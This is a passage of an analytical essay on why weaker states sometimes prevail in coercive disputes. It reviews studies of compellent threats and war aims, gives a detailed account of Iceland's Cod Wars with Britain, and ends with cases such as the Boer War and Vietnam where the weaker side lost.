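The gap in Fearon's data is much smaller in a collection of threats meant to change something rather than protect it. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) contains 210 cases in which one state demanded a material change from another and threatened to use force. In nearly half of the pairs of states, a major power threatened a minor one.

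The targets complied fully with 87 of the threats, or 41 percent. Stronger challengers, meaning those that spent more on their armed forces than the target, succeeded in 59 of 163 cases (36 percent), while the rest succeeded in 28 of 47 (60 percent). States with nuclear weapons got full compliance from targets without them in only 6 of 33 cases.

This looks like good evidence that weak states' resolve can offset power, but a threat can fail without the target winning. Sechser counts partial compliance as a failed threat, and a challenger can still get what it wanted by force, as the United States did in Kuwait in 1991. The comparisons also consider only one factor at a time. A state that spends less than its target probably makes threats only when it has a good chance of success, perhaps because its demand is small, whereas a great power can risk demanding more.

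*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) offers another reason for refusal. A weak state that gives in may look like an easy target and face further demands, so it may refuse to hand over even something it doesn't value much. In Sechser's model, a challenger that knows how much the target fears for its reputation can solve this by asking for less or offering something in return. But he argues that military strength makes challengers more likely to underestimate this fear, and so to offer too little. He illustrates the argument with the 1939 crisis between the Soviet Union and Finland, which ended in war.

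A model and one case can show that the mechanism is possible, but not that it is common. Statistical support came later from *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser, 2018), which used data on more than 200 threats and found evidence that targets give in more readily when they don't expect further challenges.

This supports both the resolve explanation and a rival one. It counts against the simple view that weak states refuse because the thing in dispute matters more to them. But if a party's stakes include everything it would lose by giving in, they include losses to later demands, and a weak state with a powerful neighbour may have much more at stake than the disputed territory suggests. Stakes defined this way are harder to measure beforehand, because an analyst can look up an island's population and distance from the capital, but not what its owner expects its neighbour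 to demand next year.

Distrust can also lead a state to refuse, since coercion fails if the target doesn't expect complying to bring relief. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that more power makes a coercer's threats easier to believe but its promises of restraint harder to believe. The paper's nationally representative survey experiment, which asked Americans about an imaginary dispute with China, supports this argument. Ordinary citizens of a superpower may be a poor guide to how a small state's government would react. But if the argument is right, a weak state that distrusts its coercer may refuse even when it would find a war unbearable.

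The challenger's own resolve also seems to matter. By Sechser's count, threats succeeded half the time (81 of 162) when the challenger mobilised troops or staged conspicuous manoeuvres, but only 6 of 48 succeeded when it didn't. This difference is larger than the one for military spending. The pattern fits the theory that costly signals reveal resolve, but moving troops towards a border also makes an attack easier, and the target may have given way for that reason.

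Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that the debate over whether nuclear threats are useful for coercion is misleading because it doesn't adequately account for selection. Their criticism affects how we should read the 6 successes in 33 cases. If some governments avoid provoking a nuclear state or quietly give it what it wants, that state will make open threats mainly against governments that are unusually hard to coerce. A low success rate would then be weak evidence of how much nuclear weapons help.

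### What the strong side wants and how its army fights

Patricia Sullivan's *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007) avoids measuring resolve. It explains why powerful states lose limited wars by distinguishing aims they can achieve through brute force from aims that need the target's compliance.

The Scholars Strategy Network's research profile, *Patricia L. Sullivan*, gives figures from an article she published a year later. Major powers' interventions for aims achievable by brute force lasted 15 months on average, and 75 percent succeeded. Interventions whose aims depended on the target's compliance lasted 36 months on average, and fewer than half eventually succeeded.

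Sullivan attributes the difference to uncertainty about what victory will require. A general staff can estimate fairly well what it would take to drive an army out of a province, but much less well how much suffering would make a population accept a government it dislikes. So a strong state may begin a war expecting light losses, find that they exceed what the aim is worth, and withdraw.

This evidence supports resolve as an explanation, because the strong side leaves when its limited tolerance for losses runs out, and the weak side's willingness to hold out is one of the things it misjudges. But the evidence also supports a rival explanation, that some aims may be harder to achieve however much either side cares. Governments also choose their aims, and they may attempt a quick conquest only when they are confident of success. An analyst can record an aim before the war begins, so the measure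 doesn't depend on who won, although aims can change during a war, as they did in Iraq after 2003.

Lyall and Wilson's finding about mechanised armies, based on 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, offers a rival explanation that is more clearly separate from resolve. Soldiers who travel in vehicles and carry their supplies with them have less contact with local people, so they learn less about who the insurgents are and punish and reward the wrong people. An army can lose for this reason even if its government cares a great deal about winning.

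How much equipment an army has doesn't depend on who wins, so this measure avoids circularity too. But Merom's trade-off implies that a government that cares little about a war has a reason to rely on vehicles and firepower, so some of the apparent effect of mechanisation could come from low resolve.

Comparisons within a single war help with this problem, because a country's stakes are the same for all its units. Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions in Iraq for this purpose. Van Wie and Jacob Walden later used the rotation of American and British units there to test how differences in unit structure affected the insurgency. They concluded that mechanisation alone is too simple an explanation and that how commanders use their forces also matters. This qualifies Lyall and Wilson's finding, but their explanation still doesn't rely on either side's resolve.

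### How much the measures predict

Measures of stakes available before a crisis seem better at predicting who will fight than who will get their way. A defender's closeness to the disputed place was moderately correlated with its willingness to go to war, but almost none of these measures would have helped much to forecast a crisis's outcome. If Fearon is right, they are weak predictors partly because challengers have already acted on them.

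The stronger side's aim is probably the most useful predictor for a government considering a war, because it can be known in advance and is associated with a difference of at least 25 percentage points in the success rate. Mobilisation is associated with a larger difference in the success of threats, about 37 points, but it can be seen only once a dispute is under way. Neither figure adjusts for other differences between the cases, so the real effects could be much smaller.

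Kertzer's result is the best reason to think that resolve itself affects outcomes, but it concerns the resolve of great powers. There is less evidence that the weaker side's resolve makes the difference. None of these studies takes a large number of unequal wars, measures what each side stood to lose before the fighting began, and uses that to predict who won. Such a study would also need to include the confrontations that strong states avoided, which are much harder to find in the historical record than wars.

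## Iceland's fishing disputes with Britain

Iceland and Britain had four disputes over fishing limits between 1952 and 1976, known as the Cod Wars, and Iceland got most of what it wanted each time. The disputes are a good test of asymmetric resolve because anyone could tell beforehand which country depended more on the fish, and because the two countries had much the same argument each time under different circumstances. Iceland's dependence on fish stayed high throughout, so it can't by itself explain why the settlements differed.

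Iceland had about 220,000 people in the mid-1970s and no armed forces beyond a small coastguard. Britain had about 56 million people and one of the world's largest navies.

### The four disputes

British trawlers began working the Icelandic grounds around 1890. In 1901 Denmark, which then ruled Iceland, agreed with Britain on a limit of three nautical miles (about 5.6 kilometres), beyond which anybody could fish. The historian Guðni Jóhannesson explains in *Did he matter?* (2003) that the Icelanders set out to change this soon after becoming fully independent in 1944, because they relied on fish for exports and feared overfishing.

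In 1952 Iceland moved its fishing limit to four miles and drew it across the mouths of its bays. This increased the area under Icelandic control from 25,000 to 43,000 square kilometres, according to the political scientist Sverrir Steinsson. The British trawling industry retaliated by banning landings of fresh Icelandic fish in Britain, Iceland's largest export market for fish. The British government had not ordered the ban but hoped it would work, although officials admitted privately that it probably broke Britain's treaties and its law on criminal conspiracy. Iceland found other buyers, including the Soviet Union and the United States. The trawler owners kept up the ban to get a promise that Iceland would not soon extend its limit again, but it ended in November 1956 without one.

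On 1 September 1958 Iceland claimed a 12-mile fishing limit, and British warships arrived at once to protect British trawlers. The trawlers fished inside designated areas while Icelandic patrol vessels tried to seize any they could reach. Britain accepted the new limit in March 1961. In return, British boats could fish in parts of the outer six miles, in certain seasons, for three years. Iceland also agreed to give six months' notice of any further extension, and either country could take a dispute over an extension to the International Court of Justice.

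A left-wing coalition that came to power in Iceland in 1971 declared this agreement over, and on 1 September 1972 it extended the limit to 50 miles. Iceland's patrol vessels had a new weapon, a cutter they towed across the wires connecting a trawler to its net. Britain hired tugs to protect the trawlers, and sent the navy in May 1973 after trawler captains threatened to sail home. A two-year agreement in November let British boats catch 130,000 tons of cod a year but kept out the biggest trawlers and reserved some grounds for Icelandic inshore fishermen. Britain still didn't recognise the 50-mile limit.

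By the time the agreement ran out in November 1975, Iceland had claimed a 200-mile fishing limit. The last dispute was the roughest, with 55 rammings in about six months. Both sides suffered damage, but the British frigates were more vulnerable, and many needed repairs in dock, according to *The Cod and the Cold War* (Guðmundsson, 2006). Iceland broke off diplomatic relations in February 1976. Under the settlement of 1 June, 24 British trawlers (30 according to Guðmundsson) could fish inside the limit for six months and take 30,000 tons in all. After that, British boats needed Iceland's permission to fish there.

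| Dispute | Limit claimed | British response | Icelandic forces | What Britain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–56 | 4 miles | Landing ban by the trawling industry; no warships | No naval confrontation | No special rights |
| 1958–61 | 12 miles | 53 warships by February 1960, a few at a time | 7 patrol vessels and a flying boat | Seasonal fishing in parts of the outer 6 miles for three years |
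| 1972–73 | 50 miles | Tugs, surveillance aircraft and 32 frigates, about 4 at a time | 5 patrol vessels, an armed whaler and an aircraft | 130,000 tons of cod a year for two years |
| 1975–76 | 200 miles | 22 frigates and 19 tugs and support ships, 6 to 9 vessels at a time | 4 main patrol vessels and 2 armed trawlers | 30,000 tons over six months |

Some writers count only three Cod Wars because Britain sent no warships in the 1950s until 1958. *Do liberal ties pacify?* (2017), for example, covers the three militarised disputes. Steinsson elsewhere includes the earlier one. This section does too, because it was the only dispute in which Britain relied on economic pressure alone. None of the four was a war in the usual sense. The only confirmed death was of an Icelandic engineer, who died in August 1973 while repairing his ship after a collision.

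Steinsson defines the winner of each dispute as the country whose last offer before Iceland extended its fishing limit was closest to the final settlement. By this standard, Iceland clearly won in 1961, since it had itself proposed in 1958 the three-year adjustment period that British trawlers received. The 1973 result looks more like a compromise. Iceland had offered 117,000 tons that spring and Britain had asked for 145,000, so the agreed 130,000 was almost halfway between. But Iceland was reportedly ready to accept 156,000 tons in July 1972, before the dispute began. If so, Britain would have done better to settle then.

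### What each side stood to lose

Fishing made up about a quarter of Iceland's economy and brought in between half and two-thirds of its export earnings, according to Steinsson's *When tiny Iceland did beat England* (Good Authority, 2016). It also provided about 15 percent of jobs. These figures overstate what Iceland would have lost by giving way, because a generous British quota would have shrunk the industry without closing it. In the autumn of 1975, however, scientific advisers from both countries examined an Icelandic report together and agreed that boats were taking too many fish. Each extra ton for Britain therefore probably left less for Iceland, either that year or later.

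In Britain, the fish mattered mainly to a few ports, above all Hull and Grimsby on the Humber, where losing the Icelandic grounds eventually contributed to thousands of job losses. The government also had reasons to resist Iceland that had little to do with fish. Narrow territorial waters let the Royal Navy sail freely near other countries' coasts, and one Foreign Office official wanted to stop the "infection" from spreading to the Faroes and Greenland. Jóhannesson lists five British motives: pressure from the industry, prestige, principle, precedent and power. By power he means that having a much stronger navy made it tempting to use it, not that Britain stood to lose power in the dispute.

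Some of Britain's stakes shrank over time. In 1958 it was defending a rule that it wanted other countries to follow. By 1975 it supported 200-mile economic zones in international negotiations and had already claimed oil and gas under the North Sea. It still wanted access to the fish, partly to give its struggling fishing industry time to adapt, but it no longer defended the rule. The gap between the two countries' stakes had therefore widened, even if Iceland cared no more than before.

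### Whether Iceland won because it cared more

The political scientist William Habeeb included the Cod Wars in *Power and Tactics in International Negotiation* (1988), a book about how weak countries bargain with strong ones. He distinguishes a country's total resources from its power on a particular issue, which depends on its alternatives to an agreement, its commitment to the result it wants, and how far it can achieve that result alone. A country with few resources can therefore have the advantage on one issue. According to Steinsson's notes, Jóhannesson agrees with Habeeb's assessment of the Cod Wars.

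Only commitment corresponds to caring more, and Iceland was clearly more committed than Britain. But its coastguard also gave it some control over the outcome. Steinsson notes that the British navy could protect trawlers only while they stayed in closely guarded zones, which limited their catches, and that neither the fishing industry nor the British government could keep this up for long. A handful of small ships could therefore make fishing off Iceland much less worthwhile without defeating the navy. An equally committed country without those ships would have had less effect.

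If commitment alone explained the outcomes, Britain should have given up each time its costs exceeded the value of continued access. This fits 1976 fairly well. British newspapers complained that the operation cost far more than the interests at stake justified, and a leak revealed that much of the expensive catch had become cat food. It fits 1958 less well, because the government sent the navy for principle and prestige as well as fish. Britain probably cared more about principle and prestige in 1958 than in 1976, but on that account most of the difference between the settlements comes from changes in Britain's stakes.

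Iceland's dependence on fish also gave its opponents a way to hurt it. The landing ban was painful at first because Iceland sold so much of its catch in Britain. Iceland then signed an agreement in 1953 to exchange fish for Soviet oil and other goods, sold more frozen fish to the United States, and found markets for salted cod in Italy and Portugal. In war-of-attrition terms, these buyers cut Iceland's monthly losses, so it could hold out longer even if it valued the fishing grounds no more than before. Iceland might have endured the ban without them, but it never had to show that much resolve.

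The disputes had the interest asymmetry that Mack described, but British domestic politics didn't fit his theory. In Mack's account, opposition at home grows until the government has to stop. In Britain the most active group was the trawling industry, which wanted the government to continue. One Foreign Office official privately admitted that the trawler owners had a "veto" over any proposal to end the landing ban. A Labour Party committee did urge its own government to negotiate in 1976, but this was late and mild compared with French opposition to the Algerian war. Britain seems to have been able to give way because most of its public cared little about the matter.

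### Allies and the base at Keflavík

Iceland was a founding member of NATO and hosted an American base at Keflavík that tracked Soviet submarines. CIMSEC's *The Cod Wars and Today* argues that no other member or combination of members could have replaced Iceland's contribution. In the summer of 1958, Iceland's prime minister and foreign minister threatened to leave NATO and send the American forces home if the Royal Navy entered the 12-mile limit. In 1960 ministers again threatened to leave NATO, and in 1973 Icelandic officials warned that the country might reconsider both its membership and the American base. Accounts differ on whether the government explicitly threatened the base in 1976 or only suggested that it might leave NATO.

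This gave Iceland leverage through Britain's allies, but its departure from NATO would also have harmed Britain directly. In 1961 the British foreign and fisheries ministers defended the settlement by saying that NATO's North Atlantic defences mattered more than the interests of Humber trawler owners and fishermen. A threat to leave the alliance could therefore influence Britain even without pressure from its allies.

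Historians disagree about how much pressure the United States and NATO put on Britain. Jóhannesson reports that the United States pressed Britain to get the landing ban removed, citing a formal American note from November 1954. Guðmundsson finds only American concern and help with imports of frozen fish. Jóhannesson's account seems better supported on this point. For 1958–61, Guðmundsson finds no sign of undue pressure from NATO or Washington, though British officials worried about how other members would react if Iceland left the alliance. Steinsson says the United States pressed Britain behind the scenes in each of the last three disputes.

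Accounts differ most over 1973. *The 1971–1973 Cod War* (Vasquez and Owsiak, 2025) concludes that NATO and the United States pressed Britain to concede. Guðmundsson writes that President Nixon refused to get involved, and that his secretary of state urged both sides to be cautious but did not pressure them. Donald Rumsfeld, then the American representative at NATO, wanted to do more, but his superiors told him to stay out of it.

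Even so, the timing in 1973 fits the alliance explanation well. Iceland announced that it would break off diplomatic relations on 3 October if the British navy was still inside the 50-mile limit. Whatever Washington did, NATO's secretary general, Joseph Luns, then persuaded Britain to withdraw its frigates on condition that Icelandic leaders came to London. The ships left by the deadline, and the two prime ministers reached a deal in mid-October.

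In 1958, by contrast, the base did not prevent a confrontation. Andrew Gilchrist, the British representative in Reykjavík, thought the United States would not allow Britain to coerce a country where it had such important strategic interests. The United States had forced Britain to back down over the Suez Canal in 1956. A few weeks later the Foreign Office recommended using the navy, which then stayed in the disputed waters for about a year and a half. According to Jóhannesson, Gilchrist's advice had almost no influence in London, so his warning is weak evidence of what ministers believed. But they must have known about the base when they took the risk of sending the navy.

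Allied pressure mattered more in 1976 because British leaders had become less worried about losing Iceland as an ally. In February, Prime Minister Harold Wilson and Foreign Secretary James Callaghan told the West German chancellor that they thought the allies overrated Iceland's importance. The chancellor, Luns and several allied governments tried to bring about a settlement. Guðmundsson dates the first real American pressure on Britain to the NATO foreign ministers' meeting in Oslo at the end of May, where Britain and Iceland reached their final agreement.

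The alliance explains the timing of the later settlements better than their terms. Most of the allies wanted the dispute to end and had little reason to care how much fish Britain could catch. The United States tended to agree with Britain about territorial waters and opposed Iceland's practice of extending its limits without agreement. An Icelandic surrender would also have ended the dispute, but the allies pressed Britain because it seemed better able to give way.

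### Leaders who could not give way

Steinsson (2015) argues in *Why Did the Cod Wars Occur and Why Did Iceland Win Them?* that domestic pressure pushed both governments to escalate but limited Icelandic leaders more. As the risk to the alliance grew, British leaders could make larger concessions because they had less to fear at home. Icelandic leaders had less room to concede, in most cases because voters constrained them more than they would have liked.

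The 1960 negotiations are good evidence for this. At a United Nations conference in Geneva that spring, Canada and the United States proposed letting coastal states claim 12 miles, while countries that had traditionally fished there could keep fishing in the outer six miles for a fixed number of years. Iceland's foreign minister later said he could have accepted this if it had led to better relations with Britain and NATO. But Guðmundsson reports that the government had a slim majority, and that at least two of its own members of parliament from the fishing districts opposed any such solution. In September the prime minister, Ólafur Thors, told his British counterpart, Harold Macmillan, that he agreed with him but that the communists would take over if he gave in.

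The British had reason to be sceptical, because a negotiator who was bluffing might have said the same thing, but they could count the votes in the Icelandic parliament themselves. Guðmundsson thinks they gave up the lesser interests of the fishing industry once they realised that the Icelandic government couldn't get a deal less favourable to Iceland approved. The 1961 agreement was close to what Iceland had proposed before the navy arrived.

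After talks in London in January 1976, Iceland's prime minister promised to try to persuade his government to accept a British catch of 55,000 tons of cod and 10,000 tons of other fish for two years. His coalition partners in the Progressive Party rejected the proposal. If those were annual figures, as seems likely, Britain would have got 130,000 tons over the two years. Four months later it settled for 30,000. The prime minister's weakness at home coincided with a gain of about 100,000 tons for Iceland, though Britain's legal position was also worsening.

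The 1973 settlement fits this pattern less well. Despite strong public pressure not to yield, the prime minister went to London and accepted a British quota 13,000 tons above Iceland's spring offer. The People's Alliance, a left-wing party in his coalition, disliked the treaty but voted for it because its ministers would otherwise have had to resign. Only six members of parliament voted against it. So Icelandic leaders could make some concessions if their coalition partners were keen enough to stay in office.

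Iceland probably benefited from the domestic limits on its leaders as well as from caring more than Britain did. Voters punished compromise partly because so much of the economy depended on fish, but several leaders privately wanted a deal that their public or their coalition would have rejected. If Icelanders had cared just as much but had let their ministers settle quietly, they would probably have got worse terms in 1961 and 1976.

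Public anger also made Iceland's threats over NATO more believable. On 15 May 1976 about 10,000 people gathered in Reykjavík, a city of some 82,000, to demonstrate against the American base. Local leaders of the governing parties, including the strongly pro-NATO Independence Party, had joined a group that blocked the roads to the base with cars, rocks and mud. Iceland's allies knew that its pro-Western ministers did not want to leave NATO, but they worried that these ministers would lose control of the issue or lose power to people who did want to leave.

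British leaders were slow to see how little room the Icelanders had for compromise. In the summer of 1972, Icelandic opposition newspapers accused two ministers of deliberately provoking the country's allies. The British press reported this as a split over the fishing limit, though the parties disagreed much more about methods than about the aim. Icelandic leaders, for their part, wrongly thought it unlikely that an ally would send warships against them. Both misjudgments made a confrontation more likely, as bargaining theory predicts when neither side knows what the other will accept.

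### The changing law of the sea

Britain was also defending a position that more and more countries were abandoning. In 1951 the World Court had ruled for Norway in a fishing dispute with Britain, and Iceland based its four-mile limit partly on that judgment. Several South American countries wanted control out to 200 miles, and at the 1958 Geneva conference the communist states supported 12 miles. Before the conference, a senior Foreign Office legal adviser had warned that Britain could not get the three-mile rule ratified there. By spring 1976 it was clear that 200 miles would become the general rule, and later that year Parliament passed a law claiming a 200-mile fishing zone for Britain.

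Britain kept limited access for three years in 1961, two years in 1973, and six months in 1976. The best explanation for this trend is that a country expecting to lose its legal case soon has less reason to insist on a long agreement, and its opponent has less reason to offer one. Steinsson's account can explain why Icelandic leaders refused to concede in 1976, but they had also faced strong pressure at home in 1960.

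The explanation is weaker for 1973, because the law at the time still favoured Britain. Britain took Iceland to the International Court of Justice in April 1972. Iceland replied that the case involved its vital interests and that the court had no authority to hear it, and never appeared. The court's *Fisheries Jurisdiction Case (United Kingdom v. Iceland) (Merits)* (1974) summarises the judgment of 25 July 1974. By ten votes to four, the judges found that Iceland could not apply its 50-mile limit against Britain or unilaterally exclude British vessels from the waters between 12 and 50 miles.

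But the judges also held that Iceland had preferential rights in those waters because of its exceptional dependence on fishing, and that both countries had to negotiate in good faith for a fair solution. Britain had asked them to declare the 50-mile claim invalid in general, but they ruled only on its effect on Britain. They knew that many countries wanted wider limits, but said that a court could not apply a new rule before lawmakers had made it.

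The International Court of Justice's judgment in the *Fisheries Jurisdiction Case* (1974) came too late to affect the 1973 agreement. It records that Britain had by then dropped its request for compensation for the harassment of its trawlers. Iceland ignored the ruling and announced its 200-mile limit less than a year later. Britain cited the judgment in the talks that followed but didn't get the access it wanted.

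This was also a commitment problem, in which the weaker country broke the bargain. The 1961 agreement allowed either side to refer a new dispute to the court, but the Icelandic opposition said at the time that Iceland had signed it under duress and that they would not respect it. They disregarded it after winning power in 1971. Britain still gained something from the agreement, because the governments that held power in Iceland until 1971 considered it binding and did not extend the limit further. British boats could therefore fish beyond 12 miles for more than a decade without another confrontation over the limit.

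Whether Britain lost depends partly on what it was trying to achieve. Clarkson (2024) argues in *The Cod Wars* that British governments knew serious opposition to Iceland's claims was untenable and never used the frigates to secure permanent access, and that they wanted a settlement and to satisfy people at home. This fits 1975–76, when Britain was mainly trying to gain time, but seems too generous for 1958. Jóhannesson's *Troubled Waters*, a thesis on Britain's fishing disputes from 1948 to 1964, mainly concludes that policymakers overestimated their power to make other states accept their view of the law.

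Iceland was too small to create the legal trend toward wider fishing limits, but it helped the trend along and later benefited from it. The court traced the idea of preferential rights for countries that depended on fishing to proposals Iceland had made at Geneva in 1958. Each time Iceland successfully extended its limits, other coastal states had another example to cite.

### Why Britain held back

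The Royal Navy could have sunk the Icelandic coastguard quickly if ordered to. Britain didn't need Icelanders to work, obey or sign anything in order to catch fish, so in principle it could have relied on brute force. Because it chose not to use that force, six or seven small Icelandic ships were able to oppose it for months at a time.

Gilchrist did propose more drastic measures. In May 1958 he suggested disabling an Icelandic gunboat, towing it to England and having a court condemn it for piracy. He later proposed seizing the *Gullfoss*, the pride of Iceland's merchant fleet, when it next called at a British port. The British government never took his more aggressive ideas seriously. Jóhannesson thinks seizing a gunboat would have united the Icelanders against Britain and brought condemnation from both friends and enemies.

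British restraint had limits. In November 1958 a British captain threatened to sink an Icelandic patrol ship if it fired on a trawler. In May 1976 the frigate *Falmouth* rammed the patrol ship *Týr* at more than 22 knots and almost capsized it. The Icelanders sometimes fired live ammunition at trawlers, and in May 1973 they hit the *Everton* with four shells. Both sides avoided deliberate killing, but they ran a real risk of accidental deaths.

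This restraint was necessary for Iceland's success, but it doesn't explain the timing or the terms. Britain avoided lethal force in all four disputes, yet it held out for about four years in the first and only about six months in the last. Britain had reasons to avoid lethal force. Iceland was an ally, the fish were worth little to most of Britain, and deaths would have made Iceland much more likely to leave NATO. Vasquez and Owsiak think the 1971–73 dispute stayed short of war because fishing limits weren't important enough to fight over and earlier disputes had shown that another solution existed.

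Force might also have undermined Britain's legal case. Thompson (2022) argues in *The Second Anglo-Icelandic Cod War (1972–73)* that using force in a modern sea dispute can jeopardise recognition of the claims involved. Britain wanted other countries to accept that its trawlers were fishing lawfully on the high seas, and sinking Icelandic patrol boats would have been unlikely to persuade them.

### If there had been no base

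If Iceland had cared just as much about fish but had been of no military interest to the Americans or the Soviets, the landing ban would probably have hurt it more. Icelandic trade negotiators thought the Soviets mainly wanted the fish, so some Soviet purchases might have gone ahead anyway. American purchases would have been less certain, because the United States helped partly to limit Soviet influence in Iceland. The trawler owners might then have got at least a temporary promise of no further extensions of Iceland's fishing limits.

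In 1961 Britain would have lacked one of its main reasons for settling. But naval protection would still have been expensive and the three-mile rule still failing, so a compromise seems more likely than a British victory. The compromise might have resembled the Geneva proposal, with more British fishing in the outer six miles. In 1973 Iceland could still have threatened to break off relations, but Luns would have had less reason to intervene and Britain less reason to withdraw its ships by the deadline. The navy might have stayed through the winter, and Britain might have got a larger quota.

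Keflavík probably brought the settlements forward and reduced the temporary British catches, but the change in the law mattered more for the final limit. Once Britain claimed 200 miles for itself, it could hardly deny Iceland the same right. Without allied pressure, Britain might have kept its frigates in the disputed waters for some months after June 1976 and obtained a longer transition, but it probably could not have stayed for many years.

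Britain's other disputes support this view. Jóhannesson's thesis also covers extensions of fishing limits by Norway, the Soviet Union, and Denmark on behalf of Greenland and the Faroe Islands. Britain protested against them all and had to admit defeat each time. The Soviet Union was far from weak and couldn't threaten to leave NATO, so neither Keflavík nor a weaker state's greater resolve can explain every case. But Norway and Denmark were also allies, and Britain may have given way for different reasons in different cases.

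The estimate could be wrong in the other direction if the alliance was what mainly restrained Britain. Against a country with no powerful allies, Britain might have arrested patrol boats or blockaded a port, and Iceland might have given up before the law changed.

Iceland's choice of claims also makes its record look more impressive. It waited for the Norwegian judgment before its 1952 extension and for the Geneva conference before claiming 12 miles. In 1972 it claimed 50 miles rather than 200, partly because a 200-mile zone would have been much harder to defend. This suggests a selection effect, since a government that chooses its timing and demands carefully will tend to win the disputes it starts. Without Keflavík, Iceland might have claimed less or waited longer, and some of the four disputes might never have happened.

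## When higher stakes do not save the weaker side

Iceland's high stakes helped it partly because Britain never tried to sink its coastguard ships or occupy the country. Other weak states and peoples had far more to lose and were still beaten. Mack and Arreguín-Toft together suggest four conditions the weaker side needs, and research on wartime losses suggests a fifth.

1. The weaker side survives the first blow, so there is time for the stronger side's losses to add up.
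2. The stronger side cares less about the outcome.
3. The stronger side holds back some of the force it could use.
4. The weaker side can impose losses that the stronger side minds.
5. The weaker side's people are willing to bear heavy losses, which doesn't follow automatically from having a lot at stake.

These conditions overlap. For example, a government that cares little about a war has less reason to use all its force. In most of the defeats below, more than one condition was missing, so it is hard to say how much each mattered.

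### Hungary and Czechoslovakia

Soviet forces crushed an uprising in Hungary in November 1956, and in August 1968 they led an invasion of Czechoslovakia to end the reforms known as the Prague Spring. Both peoples stood to lose control of their own government, while neither could have invaded the Soviet Union or threatened its survival. Judging by that imbalance, the Hungarians and Czechoslovaks should have been more determined than the Soviets. But Mack observes that resistance collapsed quickly in both countries, before the political attrition he described could begin.

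Hungarians fought Soviet tanks in the streets of Budapest, while Czechoslovak leaders told their army to stay in its barracks and the public mostly protested without weapons. Mack didn't think the choice of method was decisive. He thought even nonviolent resistance could wear down an occupier's political ability to continue, but any such method takes time. He also held that insurgents must be seen to be undefeated. People who think the resistance has already failed have little reason to risk their lives for it.

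The Soviet Union also had a good deal at stake. By Mack's account, Czechoslovak factories processed raw materials from Russia and Eastern Europe, and the country was a corridor from western Europe to the Soviet border. Armies from the west had invaded twice that century and killed millions. Soviet leaders also had reason to fear that the idea of national self-determination might spread to the other satellite states and eventually to the Soviet Union itself. Mack thought much the same was true of Hungary.

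This raised the stronger side's stakes well above the value of the disputed place, as did the American fear that concessions in Korea or Vietnam would invite challenges elsewhere. A weak state may therefore do better when its case looks exceptional, as Iceland's did when the country cited its unusual dependence on fish.

Because the resistance was brief and Soviet stakes were high, we can't tell from these two cases whether a longer struggle would have driven the Soviet army out. Mack took them as a sign that no single model could explain every conflict of this kind.

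### When the stronger side stops holding back

Weak peoples often survive a stronger enemy's first attack by turning to guerrilla warfare. But Arreguín-Toft stresses that this leaves their families and farms under the enemy's control, so the strategy depends on the enemy's restraint.

People who love their homes have a strong motive to keep fighting a restrained occupier, but an occupier prepared to attack those homes can exploit that attachment by threatening to destroy what they love.

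The Boers, the Dutch-speaking settlers of two republics in southern Africa, had to weigh this risk in March 1900, after the British captured Bloemfontein, the first of their capitals to fall. Their surviving commanders met to decide whether to surrender and were closely divided. According to Arreguín-Toft, who draws on the memoirs of the Boer general Christiaan de Wet, faith in British civility was the deciding factor in their choice to fight a guerrilla war.

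The British then held Boer civilians in concentration camps, which cut the fighters off from people who could give them food and information. The British did not intend to kill the inmates, but as many as 28,000 Boer women and children died. According to Arreguín-Toft, this exceeded the combatant losses of both sides combined. The figure excludes Black South Africans, thousands of whom died in separate camps.

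The Boers surrendered in May 1902. The camps may not fully explain this, because the British also divided the countryside with lines of small forts and swept it for fighters. Britain had large stakes too, since its leaders believed that the route to India depended on the war. But the case suggests that a strong side can make guerrilla war unbearable without wanting to destroy a people, by confining civilians and failing to keep them alive.

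In the Murid War of 1830–59, the Russians felled the Chechen forests that sheltered the guerrillas. Until then, Russian columns had lost many men and struggled for supplies while crossing the forests, and they could not use the heavy artillery needed to break the Murids' mountain strongholds.

Arreguín-Toft classes the deliberate destruction of an opponent's natural environment as barbarism because it violates the laws of war, but the earliest treaty he lists dates from 1899, forty years after this war ended. Whether or not this was barbarism, the Murids had relied on the Russians leaving the forest standing, and they lost their main protection when the Russians cut it down.

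The Murids held out for almost three decades and imposed heavy losses but still lost, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that time favours the weak. Inferring from Russia's victory that it cared more would be circular. Persuasion may also have helped end the war. In a note, Arreguín-Toft lists it among eight conflicts whose outcomes were affected by conciliation, such as bribes, amnesties, power-sharing and political reform. Some Murids may have accepted terms they could live with rather than lost their capacity to fight.

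Brutality can still backfire politically. Arreguín-Toft credits Mack with observing that people forgive the weak for abuses they would condemn in the strong. This gives the weaker side some protection, but only if someone with influence over the stronger side finds out and objects. Even then, the stronger side can win, as Britain did in South Africa despite objections to the war at home.

### Courage without the means to hurt

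At Omdurman in 1898, a British-led army killed about 10,000 Sudanese in a morning and lost around 50 men. The Sudanese were willing to die, but they inflicted few losses because they charged across open ground against modern rifles, artillery and machine guns.

Mack cites Mao, who explained this battle and Italy's war in Abyssinia (now Ethiopia) by saying that poorly armed forces always lose when they fight a modern army on its own terms. Mack also quotes the military writer E. L. Katzenbach, who thought European armies had succeeded largely because their opponents "saw fit to die, with glory, with honor, en masse, and in vain."

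Such wars met little opposition in Europe, and quick victories made them more popular. A weaker side that suffers greatly without hurting its opponent may therefore strengthen the opponent's willingness to fight. In the earlier war-of-attrition example, the weak state could win only because the strong one lost 1 a month. If that loss fell to almost nothing, the strong state could fight indefinitely, and valuing the prize ten times as much would no longer help the weak state outlast it.

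### How much loss a people will bear

Rosen (1972), in *War power and the willingness to suffer*, compared the effects of strength and willingness to bear losses in 40 international wars. When one side was stronger and the other more willing to bear losses, the odds favoured the stronger side by 60 to 40 (quoted in Mueller, 1980, *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*).

This suggests that willingness to suffer can make up for much of a material disadvantage, though usually not all of it. But the sample is small. Even if all 40 wars had matched this description, a 24 to 16 split could easily arise by chance if neither advantage mattered more than the other.

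Mueller examined Communist losses in Vietnam, the most famous case of a side that would not give up. American records listed 950,765 Communist battle deaths between 1965 and 1974. Because officers had reasons to exaggerate, Mueller reduced the figure to between 500,000 and 600,000. In a 1969 interview, the North's commander, Vo Nguyen Giap, had accepted an estimate of half a million. Mueller put the North's population and the Communists' southern supporters at about 20 million combined, which implies that 2.5 to 3 percent of them died in battle.

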